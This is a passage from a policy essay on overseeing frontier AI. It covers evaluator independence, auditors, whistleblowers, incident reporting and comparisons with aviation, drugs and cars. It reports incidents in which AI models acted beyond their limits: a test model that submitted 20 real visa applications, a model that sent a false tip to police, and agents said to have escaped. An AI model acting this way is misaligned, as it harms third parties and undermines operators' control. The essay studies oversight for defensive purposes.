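Industry money also brings back the conflict of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this conflict to the one in credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. It recommends that the work of defining "safe" be funded only from outside the industry, while AI companies help pay for shared testing equipment.

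### Keeping companies from choosing lenient evaluators

A private evaluator that is chosen and paid by the developer may lose its next contract if it finds serious faults. Anthropic has said that evaluators should hold no stock in the companies they assess and should not depend on them financially. It would like a pooled fund or the government to pay evaluators eventually. Neither source of funding exists yet, so Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work.

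METR depends less than most evaluators on the companies it assesses. Its agreement for the Mythos 5.1 assessment was unpaid, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But few other evaluators could raise that much, and METR still depends on companies for access.

An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there used to hire their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. In the experiment, published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had auditors assigned to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool, and remeasured some of the emissions to check their work. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and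 the factories cut their pollution.

An AI authority could copy most of this. It would charge every licensed developer a fee, assign the evaluators itself, and repeat some of the evaluators' planted tests. Random assignment would work less well with only three or four qualified evaluators, but the authority could at least stop a developer from keeping the same evaluator for ten years. This combination seems better than any of the three bodies alone, because private experts would do much of the testing while the government kept the power to choose them and act on their findings.

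Security would be a problem under any arrangement, because an evaluator with deep access to every frontier developer would be an obvious target for spies. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. Evaluators should do the most sensitive work on the developer's own computers, and no evaluator needs to hold copies of several companies' model weights.

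### Auditors by December 31

The White House has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Companies that signed the Accord on Super Intelligence had already pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI supports going further and making audits mandatory. The deadline is useful, but a company could meet it by hiring an auditor and showing it only a risk report. The terms of the contracts will matter more than the date, especially what auditors may see and whether they can publish without permission.

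Under the 2025 text of SB 813, a California bill, the state's attorney general would designate private organizations to certify AI models, and certification would help a developer defend itself against some lawsuits. This would give developers a reason to seek outside checks, but also a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. The attorney general could revoke an organization's designation if it lost its independence from the industry.

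The 2025 text of AB 1405 would have auditors enroll with the state and would let the public report them for misconduct. A public register would make it harder for a discredited auditor to find new clients unaware of its past, though enrollment alone doesn't show that an auditor is any good.

### Whistleblowers and false statements

Employees may know about weak monitoring long before an auditor does. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the company has violated SB 53. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

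These protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may not cover an engineer on the product team who notices that someone has switched off a classifier, or a contractor who reviews flagged conversations. California also protects employees more generally when they report violations of the law, but poor monitoring often isn't a violation. Under a license, a developer that ignored its approved monitoring plan would be breaking a legal condition, so anyone who reported it would have a much stronger claim to protection.

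Protection from dismissal may not be enough to persuade an employee whose company stock is worth millions to report a violation. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a similar reward for reporting one violation would be at most $300,000, which might not persuade a senior engineer to risk their career.

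SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against companies that deceive consumers. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had confirmed the subpoenas, which reportedly sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The FTC can compare what a company told the public with what its staff knew, but its power over deception doesn't create a general duty to monitor.

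A license could require a named executive to sign each monitoring report, as chief executives of US public companies sign their financial statements. Penalties should be heavy for deliberate falsehoods and light for mistakes that the company corrects promptly, because a developer that fears punishment for every wrong number will publish as few as possible. Planted cases can help the authority distinguish falsehoods from mistakes. If a developer reports that it detects 95 percent of attacks and the evaluator finds 60 percent, the authority can ask for the company's own test results. If those also showed 60 percent, the company had evidence that its reported figure was wrong, and the executive who signed the report should have to explain the discrepancy.

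## What carries over from aviation and what does not

Amodei's June 2026 essay, which held up the FAA as a model, also compared AI to cars and drugs, as technologies that a modern economy needs but that can kill large numbers of people if companies design or run them badly. Of these industries, aviation probably watches its products most closely after approval. But its methods suit machines that change slowly and are operated by trained crews who want them to work. Frontier models change every week, anyone can use them, and some people persistently try to make them fail.

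| Point of comparison | Airliners | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority approves | A design, each aircraft built to it, the airline and its pilots | A model, and perhaps the instructions, filters and tools around it |
| How often it changes | Major changes take years | Some part changes every week |
| How to count exposure | Flights and flight hours | Conversations, users or agents' actions, none of which suits every harm |
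| How visible harm is | Everyone knows about a crash within hours | A break-in may surface months later, and a worsening delusion may never surface |
| Whether causes repeat | Usually, because the same part fails in the same way | Software faults repeat, but attackers change their methods |
| Whether users have training | Pilots, mechanics and controllers need licenses or certificates | Almost none do |
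| Whether people try to defeat the safeguards | Rarely, and a separate security system deals with them | Constantly |
| Who investigates | The NTSB | Mostly the developer, sometimes with outsiders it lets in |
| How fast a repair reaches everyone | Months or years | Hours or days for a hosted model, never for all copies of an open-weight one |

Aviation's institutions carry over to AI better than its numerical safety targets do. An AI authority could copy the reporting duties and corrective orders fairly directly, but nobody knows how to show that a frontier model meets a one-in-a-billion target.

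### Five parts of the system worth copying

Aircraft manufacturers must report some defects before anyone is hurt, whereas AI developers mostly have to report harm only after it happens. A licensing authority could write its own list of reportable defects, such as a filter that has stopped working, an agent that exceeded its permissions, or one customer's data appearing in another customer's conversation.

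US agencies began work on the definitions in October 2026. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes voluntary federal guidance on "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions without instructions and bypasses limits its operator set. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also defines near misses and gives companies a channel for reporting both. Hoefer thinks the behavior of one of Anthropic's test models fits the definition. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August.

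The guidance excludes behavior that an outsider caused, for example by hiding instructions in a document. This exclusion makes sense for studying loss of control, but a license would have to cover those cases too.

The authority would also need to measure how long developers take to notice a defect. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. According to Hoefer, the company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A deadline that runs from discovery would not count the roughly two months before the company noticed the false tip.

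Protected near-miss reporting for AI would need a new public body. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, recalls clipping a corner of controlled airspace after another radio call drowned out part of an instruction, and reporting the mistake to NASA's confidential system. The Linux Foundation has proposed an exchange in which AI companies would share their failures, with governments as "non-controlling observers". Accascina points out that the plan has no equivalent of NASA.

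A reader of that article doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after a summer in which AI agents had escaped. The reader added that air traffic controllers can see a plane on radar without any report, whereas an AI regulator would depend on what companies volunteer. These are good objections to protecting companies, but weaker ones to protecting an engineer who admits to having switched off a classifier by mistake, which is closer to what NASA does for pilots. Auditors with access to the logs could also detect some incidents without a company's report, as radar detects planes. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) favors combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports, so a confidential channel need not replace the legal duty to report.

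Companies will still worry about lawsuits, and even in aviation the government keeps adding protection for voluntary reports. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an October order that generally exempts information shared through one government-industry partnership from public records requests. The order makes exceptions for possible crimes, deliberate falsification and reckless conduct. An AI law could keep near-miss reports out of court but leave the underlying logs available, so that victims could still prove their case.

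AI companies have barely begun to pool data. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among leading developers to share vulnerabilities, threats to their models and dangerous new capabilities, but says it is unclear how the agreement is used in detail. The agreement covers only national security and public safety, so a rise in harmful replies to users in crisis would probably fall outside it. A fuller system would need a neutral organization to host it, common definitions and figures for how much people use each model.

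Even aviation's pooled reports are hard to interpret. *Airline Close Calls*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, quotes a New York Times analysis that found the number of near misses recorded in NASA's database had more than doubled in a decade. The newspaper couldn't tell whether flying had become more dangerous or pilots had become more willing to report.

AI also has no equivalent of the NTSB. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that unless operators, regulators and investigators are separate, companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators politicize them. An AI investigation board would need the legal power to freeze logs and obtain the exact version of the model involved, along with secure computers to run it on. It would also have to be free to blame the licensing authority, which may have approved a filter that failed. Like the NTSB, it could only recommend changes, which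 can be slow to take effect. AIN's *Task Group* (2026) reported that safety gaps remained in Washington's airspace 21 months after the 2025 collision.

An airworthiness directive, aviation's binding corrective order, usually covers one type of aircraft. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so an AI authority should direct its orders at the weakness rather than at a particular model. Every licensed developer would have to test for the weakness, fix it if necessary and report the result by a set date. To enforce these orders, the authority would need a register of the versions in use and the main deployers of each, and its own set of attacks for checking repairs.

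### Where the comparison breaks down

A plane crash is obvious, but many AI harms are harder to recognize because they are spread thinly across people who were already ill, lonely or poorly protected against hackers. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains why this matters for any approval system. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong with a new drug and have extensive research on problems such as liver damage. With AI, nobody may be able to put a probability on some harms, and nobody has yet imagined others. The paper compares this to banks' stress tests before 2008, which never included a severe enough fall in house prices.

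This is a strong argument against trusting a fixed list of indicators, both in monitoring plans and in pre-release tests. It also makes random samples and public complaints more valuable, because they can reveal harms that nobody thought to list.

Attackers are a bigger problem for the comparison because, unlike a faulty valve that the FAA orders airlines to replace, they can adapt to the fix. Suppose 80 of the 100 attacks on an AI service each week use the same jailbreak, and a new filter blocks it completely. If the blocked attackers gave up, 20 attacks a week would remain. If three-quarters of them find another method within a month, the total goes back up to 80, and the filter has reduced attacks by only a fifth.

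Aviation handles hijackers and bombers through a separate security system that relies on screening, intelligence and undercover tests. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Engineers could not have calculated that failure rate from the scanners' specifications. For misuse of AI, airport security is a better model than aircraft certification, and its undercover tests resemble an evaluator's planted cases.

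Flight hours are also much easier to compare than conversations. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a month, each with 10 replies, and an AI agent carries out 10 million tasks, each with 1,000 steps. Each system causes 10 serious harms. The agent causes one harm per million tasks and the chatbot one per 10 million conversations, so the agent looks ten times as dangerous. But the agent causes one harm per billion steps and the chatbot one per 100 million replies, which makes the agent look ten times as safe. Both comparisons are valid, so an authority would have to choose a measure for each hazard, perhaps harms per user for mental health and harms per task for agents, and accept that it can't rank all models on one scale.

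Aviation's safety rules, including the one-in-a-billion standard, also draw on lessons from decades of accidents. Under *Certified Safe*, Salvador's blueprint based on FAA certification, the regulator would write a list of requirements for each AI model, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model meets them. Salvador counts both the list and the experiments among the main unsolved problems.

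Even the FAA struggles when it has no history to draw on. It wrote special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787 because its existing rules didn't cover them well. Boeing calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, two batteries failed within two weeks, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. Nearly everything about a frontier model is as new as those batteries were, so an AI authority should expect its early estimates to be wrong by large factors and be ready to revise them.

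Finally, aviation puts trained people between the machine and the public. Carpenter and Ezell make a similar point about medicine, where doctors control who gets a drug. A business that deploys an AI model has no such profession, and it may know less about the model than the developer does. A license could require verified training for users of a few dangerous tools, but it would be absurd to require everyone who uses a chatbot to be licensed.

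### Where AI is easier to investigate and repair

In September 1994, a Boeing 737 rolled over and crashed near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 people on board. Its flight recorder stored only about a dozen measurements, and rudder position wasn't one of them. The NTSB took four and a half years to conclude that the rudder had most likely moved the wrong way because a valve jammed. In 2002, the FAA ordered airlines to install a redesigned rudder system and gave them six years to do it.

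An AI developer can investigate a failure much faster than air crash investigators can investigate an accident. If the developer has kept the conversation, it can read the full text and run the same version of the model on the same request 1,000 times to measure how often the model fails. Crash investigators can't repeat an accident this way. The developer can then test a fix and give it to every user of a hosted model within days. OpenAI replaced its flattering version of GPT-4o less than a week after finishing the rollout.

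These advantages disappear if the company hasn't saved the conversation and the version of the model. Speed can also do damage, because a bad update can reach every user at once unless the developer releases it in stages. A badly designed aircraft part reaches the fleet gradually, which gives airlines time to notice the fault.

### When Boeing's employees approved Boeing's work

The FAA can't check every calculation behind a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's own employees approve work on its behalf. Under the arrangement Boeing has used since 2009, the company selects and pays these employees, and they report to its managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role in the years around the MAX crashes. The FAA office that oversaw them had a little over 40 staff.

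The FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing as the MAX neared approval. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA initially let Boeing handle 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans. By November 2016, Boeing was handling 79 of 91. That year, Boeing also made MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes, considerably more powerful. Some of the FAA's certification engineers learned of the change only after the first crash.

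The House committee that investigated the MAX found that several Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had failed to do so. In 2013, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might require more certification work and pilot training. One of the FAA's representatives agreed that Boeing could treat MCAS as an addition to an existing system. In an internal survey in late 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

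Defenders of delegation usually say the FAA has no alternative. Daniel Elwell, then its acting head, told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Company engineers also know the aircraft best. Congress kept the system but tightened it in 2020. The FAA must now approve each representative, and the law forbids company managers to interfere with them. The agency had already taken back the final inspection of each new MAX in 2019, and it didn't begin sharing that work with Boeing again until September 2025.

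AI companies that test themselves have even more freedom than Boeing had, because Boeing's employees had to apply the FAA's rules, while a developer usually writes its own. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law would change this only partly. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the government would develop its test methods with the companies, and that yearly audits would check whether each company had followed its own framework. The government's evaluator couldn't block a release, and a company could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. The institute suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessments might be faster and more independent.

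An authority with limited staff could still let developers run routine tests that have an agreed method and a clear pass mark. It should assess new hazards itself, because a company can easily describe something new as a small addition, as happened with MCAS. It should also approve the people who sign the results, give them a direct line to its staff, and repeat some of the tests. Suppose a developer runs 200 tests and misreports five. If the authority repeats 20 at random, it has about a 41 percent chance of including at least one of the five. A developer that did this for four releases in a row would have an 88 percent chance of being caught.

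### What drugs and cars can add

Drug monitoring is a better guide than aviation to harms that look like ordinary illness. A drug regulator can rarely identify the cause of such a harm from a single case, so it compares rates of illness between groups. An AI authority would have to do the same for mental health. But data on a drug can accumulate for decades because the molecule stays the same, whereas a developer may replace its AI model within months.

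The drug system also shows that conditions on an approval can be hard to enforce. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the manufacturers had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI license should therefore set a deadline for each promised study and state the penalty for missing it.

Cars resemble chatbots in that untrained people use them every day and manufacturers can update some of their software remotely. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator relies mainly on complaints, defect investigations and recalls. This approach suits products that deployers build on an approved model, such as a shop's customer service assistant, since no authority could approve them all in advance. It is too lenient for the frontier models themselves, because a recall begins only after somebody has found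 the defect.

### Critics and defenders of the comparison

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026) that approval in advance is the wrong focus for regulation, because nobody can predict every task, tool and setting in which a model will operate. He says regulators should instead assess a model's behavior continuously, investigate incidents and protect companies that disclose problems in good faith. Stoica is also executive chairman of Arena, which ranks AI models, so he might benefit from greater demand for assessments.

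Stoica's case for continuous assessment is persuasive, but it doesn't count against the aviation model as a whole. The essay calls its alternative an "AI Safety Management System", and safety management systems are already standard in aviation. The FAA has required large airlines to have them since 2018 and extended the requirement to aircraft manufacturers in 2024. The comparison with imprisonment is also strained, because although society doesn't jail people for what they might do, it already stops them from flying airliners until they have passed a test.

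Other critics would regulate something other than the model. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, prefers to apply existing laws within each industry, but also supports reports of serious incidents inside AI companies and access for independent evaluators. Relying on industry rules is a problem because one fault in a model can affect hospitals, banks and schools at once, and each regulator may see only a few cases. *Post-Deployment Regulatory Oversight for General-Purpose Large Language Models* therefore recommends supplementing existing industry rules with general oversight after release, possibly through a new agency.

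The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate large developers as companies, instead of regulating models or uses. This has a partial precedent in aviation, where the FAA certifies airlines as well as aircraft. An AI authority could likewise license the developer once, check its monitoring department thoroughly, and then review each new model more quickly.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that policies meant to keep powerful AI in a few hands, including licensing, concentrate power and create single points of failure. It favors resilience instead, meaning that society should prepare to absorb attacks and accidents, for instance by fixing software flaws faster. This is the best answer available for open-weight models. But resilience also depends on information. A hospital can defend itself better if somebody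 tells it which attacks are becoming common, and the developer may be the first to know. Anthropic's framework combines duties for developers with investment in resilience, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains.

Some critics object mainly to who is making the proposals. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race it wanted to slow down. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei agrees, at least in principle. He wrote in November that big tech shouldn't be trusted to regulate itself, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Boeing's history is a good reason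 to hold Anthropic to that principle.

Defenders of the comparison usually begin with aviation's safety record. *Certified Safe*, published before the Washington collision, counted only two deaths in US commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. The record is still remarkable with that collision included, but certification deserves only part of the credit, because pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation also contributed. A country that adopted certification without these other measures shouldn't expect the same results.

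*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups frontier AI with aviation, nuclear power and some dangerous biological research as "security-critical", and proposes a legal duty to report incidents after release. The comparison depends only on whether failures could be severe enough that the government needs to know about them, so it can hold even if models don't resemble aircraft.

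Amodei doesn't expect the comparison to last. He writes in the June essay that the most powerful systems may come to look less like airplanes and more like nuclear materials that someone could turn into a weapon, and would then need stricter rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) already goes beyond aviation by proposing speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The FAA has never limited how fast Boeing may design aircraft. Aviation can learn from its accidents because even the worst crash does limited harm. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, the authority could not wait for an accident to learn from.
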